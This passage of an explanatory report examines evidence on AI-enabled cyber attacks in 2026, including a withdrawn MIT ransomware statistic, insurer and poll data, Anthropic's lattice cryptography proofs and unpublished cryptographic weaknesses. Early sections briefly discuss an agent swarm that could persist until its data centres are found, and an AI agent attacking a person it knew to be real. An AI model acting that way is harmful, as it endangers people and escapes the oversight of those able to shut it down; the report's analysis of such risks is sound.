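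Tait's point does weaken the claim that such a swarm would be "persistent", though. If the swarm depends on a few data centres, the people who run them can switch it off, provided they realise what is happening. Simple malware would remain on the devices, but it could no longer invent new attacks. The dangerous period would be before anyone found the data-centre machines, and the record of noticing stray agents in 2026 is mixed.

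### An excuse for talk of doom?

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, told Johnson that the hacks deserved serious attention, but that he saw "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". As he described the reasoning, AI will be able to hack everything, so it can control everything, so it will kill everyone. Sean Lawson, who writes about the rhetoric of cyber threats, made a related complaint in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026).

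The argument is weak at two steps. The first is from breaking into a system to running it, since attackers can steal a hospital's files without being able to operate its equipment. The second is from controlling many computers to killing everyone, which is a much larger step than the argument allows. Citing the Hugging Face incident as proof of that second step leaves out most of the argument.

Amodei's passage mostly doesn't go that far. He predicts financial damage that would grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Someone can also use an incident to support a larger cause and still describe the incident correctly. Guerrero-Saade's objection is a good reason to ask what each incident adds to an argument, but it can't show that the argument is false.

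The sceptics mostly wanted more familiar measures. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, told Johnson that companies could monitor their agents, restrict what they are allowed to do and look for abnormal behaviour, though this would make the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Anthropic partly agrees, attributing its incidents to poor security as well as the model's faults. AISI's replay suggests that security alone would not be enough, because an agent that attacks a person it knows to be real is unsafe wherever it has internet access, including when paying customers use it.

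Amodei first proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that someone outside the company could report such incidents. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also called for laws that would require risk assessments and let the government block risky training. Those laws would come closer to the accountability Martin had called for in September. The botnet is still unexplained, and the period Amodei's forecast covers does not begin until March 2027.

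## Counting attacks: a withdrawn ransomware figure, insurance data and household polls

Individual incidents, however well documented, cannot show what share of all attacks involve AI or whether attacks have become more common. Several organisations have tried to measure one or the other. The most widely repeated figure, that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks, came from a paper that MIT later withdrew.

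### The 80% figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Many groups now also steal the files and threaten to publish them. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI. Two of its four authors had posts at MIT's Sloan management school, and two worked for the security company Safe Security.

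The team labelled whole criminal groups as users of AI and counted all of their attacks, without checking each attack for signs of AI. Their data for 2024 contain 2,811 attacks by ten groups. Eight of the groups had the label, and they carried out 2,272 of the attacks (80.83%). The two other groups, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539. With this method, if one member of a group uses a chatbot to tidy up an email, all of the group's attacks that year count as AI attacks.

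The 2,811 attacks were also only some of the ransomware attacks in 2024. In a passage about 2023 and 2024, the paper attributes almost 80% of all ransomware attacks to the ten groups. If that held for 2024, the eight labelled groups carried out about 65% of all attacks that year, not 80%. Another table in the paper labels all ten groups "AI-associated", which would make the share of the 2,811 attacks 100%.

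The evidence for the labels was thin. For four of the eight groups, including LockBit, the largest, the authors cited overviews from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks in 2024, they cited a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025. Only the source for FunkSec, the smallest group with 74 attacks (2.6% of the total), had a title that described a group as already using AI. The authors also called WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered. Both attacks date from 2017 and spread by following fixed rules, so the authors apparently counted ordinary automation as AI.

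The claim became stronger as others repeated it, although the attacks were already "AI-Driven" in the paper's subtitle. According to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, an MIT Sloan blog post had the headline "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence". Sivesind (2025) told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) linked to the paper in *Artificial intelligence used in 80% of ransomware attacks*, so readers could have found the list of ten groups and added up the columns.

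Kevin Beaumont, who had tracked many of these groups, objected that the paper, "without any evidence", described almost every major one as using AI. He also pointed out that Safe Security sold an AI product and that MIT academics sat on its advisory board, which the paper did not disclose. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the spread of WannaCry in 2017, laughed at the method, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT then took the paper off its website and said a revised version was coming, Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reported.

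The critics were right about the method, but the true share isn't necessarily small just because the 80% estimate was bad. Beaumont went further and wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. Beaumont's reason was that firms called in after attacks mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Those findings are good evidence of how criminals got in but weaker evidence about AI, since a criminal can use a stolen password and still have a model write the ransom note or the code. Later evidence also counts against the flat denial. By mid-2026 the security company Sysdig had documented a ransomware operation, JADEPUFFER, that ran from the first search of the network to the destruction of data without a human operator.

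### When a victim or an insurer decides

IBM's yearly study of data breaches counts individual incidents, which is an improvement on counting by group. *AI is driving more breaches, at an average cost of $6m* (Davison, 2026) reports IBM's finding that AI had enabled one in four malicious breaches. That was 56% more than a year earlier, so the previous share must have been about 16%. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study among 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026.

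IBM's figure relies on reports from the breached organisations, and Davison mentions no technical test that a breach had to pass to count as AI-enabled. Most of these breaches involved deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI. A company that has wired money to a deepfaked chief executive probably knows how it was deceived, but it is much harder for a victim to tell whether malware was made with AI. Some of the rise from 16% to 25% may therefore come from victims who had read more about AI and were quicker to suspect it. The study also ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it does not capture the effect of the 2026 models.

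According to Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), the insurer paid for no losses from "AI-specific" attacks in the first half of 2026. This category covers attacks on AI models and the misuse of AI agents. No claim showed signs of a fully automated attack or of a vulnerability that a leading AI model had discovered.

Yet the same report describes a finance chief who sent money for an urgent acquisition after an audio call with AI voice clones of the company's chief executive and a well-known lawyer. The insurer recovered all the money. This would count as an AI-enabled attack in IBM's study. Resilience treats it as ordinary deception, and it produced no loss, so it does not change the finding of zero. The two results are compatible, but a headline writer could use IBM's to attribute a quarter of the problem to AI, or Resilience's to attribute none of it.

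Resilience does think AI has had an effect, by making deception more convincing. Losses that began with someone being fooled rose from 17.7% of all losses in early 2024 to 85.3% in early 2026. A share can rise because everything else has fallen, though, and the report includes enough figures to check. Multiplying the number of claims per 100 policies by the proportion that led to a loss and by the average loss gives the total loss per 100 policies. For the first half of 2026:

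45.9 × 0.034 × $470,000 ≈ $733,000

The last two columns of the table are calculated this way and assume that the published figures all describe the same claims.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Claims with a loss | Average loss | Share of losses from deception | Total loss per 100 policies | Loss from deception per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | 17.7% | $2.64 million | $0.47 million |
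| Second half of 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | $907,000 | 41.3% | $2.52 million | $1.04 million |
| First half of 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | 46.9% | $1.93 million | $0.90 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | $477,000 | 75.2% | $1.22 million | $0.92 million |
| First half of 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | 85.3% | $0.73 million | $0.63 million |

Losses from deception rose by about a third over the two years, with a peak in late 2024, while their share of total losses rose almost fivefold. The share rose mainly because losses that came through suppliers nearly vanished, falling from 81.5% of the total to 2.3%. The latest row may be too low, since recent claims can still grow. Even so, these figures show no sign of a surge in losses from AI-assisted fraud, at least among this insurer's customers.

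### Marsh's two fortnights

In November, Marsh, a broker that arranges cyber insurance for companies, released figures showing that its clients had notified it of 48 incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October (Reuters, *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*, 2026).

Small counts jump around by chance. If incidents arrive independently at a steady rate, a count typically varies by about its own square root, so a fortnight with 48 could easily have had 41 or 55. The later count is 105 / 48, or about 2.2 times the earlier one, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the true ratio:

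2.19 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/105 + 1/48)) ≈ 1.6 to 3.1

If the underlying rate had not changed, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided the incidents were independent.

The incidents may not have been independent, because a single flaw in a popular product can hit dozens of companies in the same week. Such incidents are closer to one event than to dozens of separate ones. If 40 of the 105 had come from one such flaw, the remaining 65 would be 1.4 times the May figure, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.0, which includes the possibility of no rise. Marsh's figures, as Reuters reported them, do not include the number of incidents that had a common cause.

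Other explanations probably account for less. Growth in Marsh's client base could explain the whole rise only if the number of clients had more than doubled in five months, which is hard to believe, but 10% more clients would bring the ratio down to 2.0. The May fortnight included a public holiday in the United States, when people may put off reporting. Clients who had spent the summer reading about Mythos may have started to report events they would once have ignored. Marsh also chose which two fortnights to compare. If late May was unusually quiet and late October unusually busy, the figures for the months in between would show a much smaller rise.

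Insurers also use the word "incident" broadly. At Resilience, claims per 100 policies rose by 36% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, largely because of lawsuits that alleged wrongful data collection and involved no hacking. Only 3.4% of the claims in early 2026 involved a loss. Marsh's incidents may be more serious on average, but a doubling of notifications does not mean that damage doubled.

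Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber business in the United States and Canada, told Reuters that "we could attribute AI to a significant number of these" because attackers showed signs of using AI tools to find vulnerabilities. Her judgement is plausible, since she sees many cases, and it fits what Google and others were reporting by then. But she gave no number, and she also mentioned that organisations were taking longer to contain attacks, which is a problem on the victims' side. As a broker, Marsh also gains when companies worry enough to buy insurance. The research company GlobalData expects cyber premiums to grow by 6.9% in 2026 and 10% in 2027.

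Reuters was careful to use "coincide" in its headline, since the two counts can't show more than that. But it went further in the article's first sentence, writing that AI was "leading to more incidents".

### What the household polls could have missed

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about their experience of cyber incidents in June 2026 and again in September. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase in the share who had experienced one. The polls have an advantage over Marsh's data because they sample the whole adult population and don't depend on who buys insurance. The title is a little stronger than the finding, since the polls may have been too small to detect an increase.

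How small a change could it see? Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a separate survey on Ipsos's panel in October, had 2,015 respondents. Suppose each incident poll had 2,000, and that 10% of them reported an incident. The difference between the two polls would then need to exceed about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

before it counted as statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With roughly 270 million adults in the country, 1.9 points is about five million people. Even a true rise of that size would escape notice about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the rise would have to be nearly three points, from 10% to almost 13%.

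Pollsters count some answers more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. This weighting also makes small changes slightly harder to detect. If 2,000 weighted answers gave the same precision as 1,500 unweighted ones, the smallest significant change would be about 2.1 points.

The 10% is an assumption, and the right figure depends greatly on the question. Thomson-DeVeaux (2026), in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams*, reports that about one in ten adults in a Gallup survey said a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household in the previous year. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), 17% said they had ever lost money to a scam. Gottfried, Park and Anderson (2025), in *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*, found that 29% had ever had an account hacked, 10% had suffered a ransomware attack, and 73% had experienced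 some kind of online scam or attack.

Poll questions about a long period can easily miss a recent change. If a September poll asks about the past 12 months, the June poll already covered nine of them. If attacks became 50% more frequent over the summer, the share of respondents reporting one in the past year would rise only from 10% to about 11.3%, a change that a poll of 2,000 would probably miss. A question about the past month would show a change sooner, but fewer people would have anything to report.

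Edelman's result still makes it unlikely that attacks on ordinary people doubled between June and September, unless the questions covered a long period or people did not notice the attacks. Some of the warnings in spring would have led readers to expect something visible by then.

The polls and Marsh's data can both be accurate. Marsh counts incidents at companies, while the polls count people who know that something has happened to them. A company that catches an intruder may notify its broker without its customers hearing about it. Most of what people experience at home is scams and stolen passwords, and criminals had little need of a model that finds zero-days for those. The dates also differ. The second poll took place in September, and Marsh's high count comes from the end of October, a month that some specialists had singled out for its run of serious incidents. Another poll in November,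 or Marsh's own counts for June and September, would help decide between these explanations.

Crime statistics are a weak check on either source because few victims go to the authorities. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), only 28% had reported a scam to local or state authorities and 15% to federal ones. If the federal share rose from 15% to 20%, federal counts would rise by a third even if the number of crimes stayed the same.

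### Breaches, ransomware and faster exploitation

Several, but not all, of the wider measures got worse in 2025 and 2026. Stevenson (2026) collected some of them for Newsweek in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, after attacks on FIFA and a US Air Force cloud system. Security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) covers the vulnerabilities of 2025.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
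|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that CISA added to its list of those attackers have exploited | 245 in all of 2025 | 246 by 30 September 2026 | Stevenson |
| Data breaches counted by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit | About 2,200 in the first half of 2025 | 1,969 in the first half of 2026 | Stevenson |
| Ransomware incidents in IBM's study | 34% | 39% | Davison |
| Serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation | 71 in 2024 | 146 in 2025 | Rapid7 |
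| Median time from a flaw's publication to its place on CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5.0 days | Rapid7 |

CISA's list grew about 34% faster per day in 2026 than in 2025. The list is probably the best of these measures, since the agency sells nothing and adds a flaw only when it has evidence that somebody has exploited it. But it doesn't count victims, so a flaw that a spy used once adds as much to the total as one that criminals used on 10,000 companies. The increase can also come from better detection.

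The fall in data breaches is no more conclusive. Specialists told Stevenson that ransomware and the exploitation of flaws had intensified, but that incomplete records and changing disclosure rules made it impossible to give a definite figure for cyber attacks as a whole. The number of people affected is even less reliable. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse recorded 343 million exposures in the first half of 2026, of which 275 million came from a single breach of Canvas, a platform that schools and universities use. The attackers themselves had claimed the 275 million, while public filings had confirmed about 18,400 people. Without the attackers' figure, the total for the half-year is 68 million.

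Figures for the speed of exploitation need similar care. Resilience cites an industry-wide mean of minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average exploit a flaw a week before its patch. A few extreme cases can produce this mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though users had three days to install the patch in nine of the ten cases. The median is plus three. VulnCheck and Rapid7 include different flaws in their catalogues, so VulnCheck's median of 80 days for the first half of 2026 does not show that attackers had slowed down since Rapid7 measured five.

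The trend towards faster exploitation is still fairly convincing. Both the mean and the median in Rapid7's data fell, the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. But the figures end in 2025, so models like Mythos cannot explain the fall. Earlier AI tools may have contributed, but so may more organised criminals or quicker work at CISA.

The security company CrowdStrike found that, after breaking in, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to start spreading through a victim's network in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. CrowdStrike also recorded an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI. This figure counts those attackers' activity whether or not AI helped with a particular attack, so it has some of the weakness of the MIT paper.

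### What would settle AI's share

A trustworthy percentage would start with a random sample of incidents, chosen before anyone knew whether AI was involved. The people who examined each victim's systems would record what AI did at each stage and how they knew. They would also need the option to answer "unknown", which neither the MIT paper's method nor a simple count of AI-enabled breaches allows.

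In a hypothetical example, investigators examine 400 randomly chosen ransomware attacks. They find good evidence that attackers used AI in 100, good evidence that they didn't in another 100, and no evidence either way in the remaining 200. The share of the sample that involved AI could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Sampling error adds only about four or five points at each end, so examining 4,000 attacks in the same way would barely narrow the range. Investigators would narrow it more by finding evidence about the unresolved cases.

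If investigators gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the time of an attack and the addresses involved, the companies could search their logs for matching requests. A match would be strong evidence that the attacker used AI, but the lack of one would mean less because attackers may use stolen accounts or open-weight models. Some cases would therefore always remain unknown.

Better data from insurers would be easier to get. Marsh could publish its incidents for every fortnight of the year, with the number of clients, the type of attack and which incidents shared a cause. Resilience already publishes claims per 100 policies, which adjusts for growth in its customer numbers. These figures alone would not show AI's role, but they would show whether attacks on companies had increased.

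Even a perfect figure for the share of attacks that use AI would not measure how much crime AI has caused. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in a year and use AI in 800 of them, but would have carried out 950 without it. AI's share is 80%, but it added only 50 attacks, or 5% of the total. Estimating this uplift requires judging what the same criminals would have done with their old tools. IBM's one in four, Marsh's "significant number" and the withdrawn 80% are all attempts to estimate AI's share.

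## The lattice cryptography results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published proofs, found by its AI, about the encryption that the US government had chosen to withstand quantum computers. Anyone with the training can check these proofs, whereas outsiders can rarely recheck a count of cyber attacks, because victims, insurers and security firms hold the records. On 2 December, US officials warned about other, unpublished AI discoveries. Many people thought the two announcements were about the same discoveries, although they had almost opposite implications for which encryption to trust.

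### What lattice cryptography protects

Before a browser sends a password to a website, the two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that a stranger may be watching. The browser also checks a digital signature to confirm that the site is genuine. Most websites do this with RSA or elliptic curves, methods from the 1970s and 1980s. A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could break both. Nobody has built one large enough, but spies can store encrypted data today and read it if one is built, so governments want replacements in place early.

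The replacements, called *post-quantum cryptography*, run on ordinary computers and rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer. Many of them use a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a common design, the public key is a long list of equations that are all slightly wrong. Finding the secret would be simple algebra if the equations were exact, but the errors make it like looking for the grid point closest to a given spot, which takes far too long in hundreds of dimensions.

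The US standards agency, NIST, has two main lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys smaller and the calculations faster. An attacker might be able to exploit these patterns, and some cryptographers worried about this before the AI results. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), for example, carries a warning that no expert would recommend basing security on ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind.

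### One attack and three reassuring papers

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview had helped weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that was not protecting any real system. The November results came from an internal research version of Claude and filled four papers. Three support the security of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack that runs in *quasi-polynomial* time on the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on.

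That term describes how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. If *n* is the size of the problem, a polynomial cost such as *n*³ grows slowly, and an exponential cost such as 2^*n* soon becomes impossible. A quasi-polynomial cost, such as *n* to the power log₂(*n*), lies in between:

| *n* | *n*³ | *n*^(log₂ *n*) | 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2^12 | 2^16 | 2^16 |
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
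| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1024 |
| 2,048 | 2^33 | 2^121 | 2^2048 |

Doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies the quasi-polynomial running time by about two million and the exponential running time by 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. Designers of encryption want the exponential growth shown in the last column, because they can then defeat a faster attacker by making the keys a little longer.

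None of these numbers is the running time of Anthropic's attack. The formula for that running time leaves out a multiplier in the exponent that can be large, and the attack also needs a large quantum computer. If the exponent were 16 × (log₂ *n*)², for example, the attack would take 2^1024 steps at *n* = 256, far more than the 2^256 of the exponential method, and it would not become faster until *n* reached about 1,900.

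*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even those are far out of reach. An MIT cryptographer said the new attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

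The attack also gains most as *n* grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256. They become stronger by combining more components of that size.

The result is a concern because CIRG expects people to improve the attack in the near future, and nobody knows whether the improvements will matter at real key sizes. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considered both standards among the strongest available.

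### How outsiders could check it

The panel listed what the discovery did and did not affect, which few of the year's AI announcements had done.

| System | Finding |
|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA as people use them | The new attack costs vastly more than older ones |
| Structured lattices with a much larger *n* | Security against quantum computers grows much more slowly than experts had believed |
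| Unstructured lattices, which are less efficient | Anthropic found no better attack, and other results strengthen the theory behind them |
| Any mainstream lattice system, attacked with ordinary computers | Anthropic found no better attack |

The computer proof checker Lean had already checked the proofs. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption*, reports that AI models wrote out the proofs of 132 main theorems for Lean. Cryptographers can spend months arguing about whether a proof works, and Lean's check leaves much less room for such disputes. In the summer of 2026, for example, Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed a much faster quantum attack that would have threatened lattice cryptography in general. Other researchers responded with a theorem that appeared to rule out the approach.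 Simon revised the paper in October, but the other researchers did not withdraw their objection.

Lean could not show whether the theorems affected anyone's security. People had to estimate the computing resources the attack would need at real key sizes, and the panel did this in the two weeks after 16 November, when Anthropic gave the results to several panel members. The newly formed panel has 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). Other cryptographers can repeat the estimate from the published papers, so readers do not have to rely on the panel's reputation alone.

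The second half of the table is harder to check. A proof checker can confirm that an attack works, but not that somebody searched hard for a better one and failed. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Without those details, "found no better attack" could describe anything from an afternoon's work to a month of work by thousands of agents.

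### From rumour to headline

Careful preparation did not prevent a scare. Alexander Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that AI had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, adding that it did not concern RSA. His post was accurate, but it gave worried readers reason to expect something dramatic without giving them a way to judge the result.

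Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of the early talk to a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Aaronson was guessing, but people apparently read the remark as inside knowledge. The guess was fairly accurate, since two companies had serious findings that they had not published.

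Before the results were available to read, newspapers were asking whether AI could break encryption. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, because a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break any system that people use.

The specialist press was mostly calm after the papers and the panel's assessment came out together on Monday 30 November. That evening, CyberScoop published *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* (Otto, 2026). The next day, Ryan (2026) went through the standards one by one in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, for engineers deciding whether to change anything. Privacy International addressed the rumour for general readers in *Mathematics, cryptography and AI*.

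The news on Wednesday was more confusing. Shortly after noon in London, Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reported that the British agency advised keeping to the existing timetable for changing encryption. About eight hours later, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the US National Security Agency wanted operators of sensitive government systems to speed up. Both agencies had good reasons because they were responding to different things, but few readers could have known that only the British advice was a response to the lattice papers.

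Fortune's headline began *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) and went on to mention the NSA's warning. Anyone who concluded that the breakthrough had prompted the warning would have taken the NSA's advice to be the opposite of what it was. The NSA was urging people to adopt the new standards quickly, while the lattice papers raised a distant doubt about them.

On Thursday, Deccan Chronicle ran a news agency story titled *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026). The same day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. NIST did not comment until 5:33 p.m., when it posted a short statement that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It also told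 organisations to speed up the switch to those standards, starting with their most important systems.

NIST's statement agreed with the panel, but it came three days after the papers and a day after the NSA's warning. In the blog post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, security specialist Soghoian (2026) points out that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the unpublished discoveries, which were by then most people's main worry.

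### The discoveries that nobody has published

The NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office issued the warning on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several cryptographic methods that are not on its approved list for such systems, but it did not claim that anyone had broken them. Some of these methods also protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies.

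On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics. Reporters had at first been unsure whether the lattice papers were involved, but the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers or to NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

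The public therefore does not know which methods are weak, how much an attack would cost, or whether it needs a quantum computer. Outsiders have made guesses, which Soghoian collected:

- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's list that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers.
- Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken".
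- Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

Valsorda's and Schneier's accounts agree, but they may not be independent, and neither man has seen a published attack. In its guidance, the NSA allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet, which is slight evidence that the agency does not expect that version to fail soon. Prince's advice may be a precaution.

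Even if Schneier's source is right, the attack may be too slow to use, because cryptographers call a system "broken" when any attack beats the strength it is supposed to have. The best known attacks on P-256 take roughly 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be a historic result, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. If the attack took 2^60 steps, the same machine would finish in just over a second. The officials' wording fits the first case better, but they have published nothing that would let anyone calculate the number of steps.

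The two companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Such a change is expensive, which makes it better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish theirs, with a 2030 deadline for protecting keys in their most important systems. Ordinary organisations can follow the advice without knowing the secret, because a large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves anyway. CIRG had also recommended the change, ideally with *hybrids* that combine two unrelated methods, so that an attacker has to break both.

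The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for withholding the evidence behind the June order. Coordinated disclosure is normally designed for flaws that can be fixed in weeks or months, but replacing the encryption in banks, cars and power stations takes years. Publishing an attack early would help anyone who has stored intercepted messages to decrypt them.

The companies could still have made their claim easier to check later by publishing hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did in April for its undisclosed software flaws. The hashes would eventually show who had found what, and when. If the attack is cheap enough to run, an outsider could also choose a test key and ask the finders to recover it. That would prove the claim without revealing the method, but foreign spies would learn where to look.

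AI-powered cryptography research may become more secret. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is entitled to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not.

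The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes. A weakness that worries its defenders may be useful to its spies. Soghoian notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses. The proposed clearances could also exclude many of the people best able to check a result. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work.

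## What the public fears, and why cyber attacks became a central example

Throughout 2026, AI companies, spy agencies and newspapers used hacking as an example of the harm AI could do. American polls only partly support the idea that hacking is also what people fear most about AI. Most respondents say they are concerned when asked about AI and cyber attacks, but when they can choose from a list of possible harms, more of them worry about jobs. Hacking comes closest to first place in questions about privacy and data security, but people can lose both without being hacked.

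### What the pollsters asked

Seven polls from 2025 and 2026 each measured part of the public's concern. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025) covers hacking directly. The survey of scam victims by Gottfried and colleagues, discussed earlier, also asked whether AI would make scams more common. Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cover personal data. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a Gallup poll about foreign governments. Anthropic (2026) gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between two.

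| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 14–20 April 2025; 9,397 adults | Will AI make online scams and attacks more or less common? | 68% more common |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | How concerned are you about "Cyberattacks with AI"? | 85% at least somewhat concerned |
| Gallup, in Semafor | Published October 2025 | How likely are foreign governments to use AI to attack the US in the next 20 years? | Nearly 90% at least somewhat likely; 43% very likely |
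| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Which of these 20 harms concern you, and how much? | 64% worried about job loss; criminal use in the top five |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; US adults | Will AI make your personal information more or less secure? | 71% less secure |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | What impact will AI have on personal privacy and data security over the next 10 years? | 69% negative |
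| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% people; 33% agents |

All seven polls covered only the United States, so they cannot show whether people elsewhere worry about the same things.

### Many people's worry, few people's first worry

The 85% figure depends partly on the answers Verasight offered. People could say they were extremely, very or somewhat concerned, but had only one way to say they were not. Someone with a mild worry had to choose "somewhat", as 27% did. Counting only those who were extremely (32%) or very (26%) concerned gives 58%. That is still a majority, but it doesn't show that cyber attacks worried people more than other effects of AI did.

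In an invented example, 85 people in 100 are concerned about AI cyber attacks and 80 about AI taking jobs. If a pollster asked the same 100 people for their single biggest worry, 50 might say jobs and 10 cyber attacks. Both results would be accurate, and a headline could report either.

Anthropic asked people to flag each harm that concerned them and then rate how much it worried them on a five-level scale. Job loss came first, followed by "cognitive dependency" (people becoming unable to think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%, and no other harm worried a majority. Criminal use of AI was in the top five, but its figure must have been about 50% or lower, even though Anthropic counted everyone who chose at least the second level. The gap from 85% is more striking because criminal use includes fraud as well as hacking.

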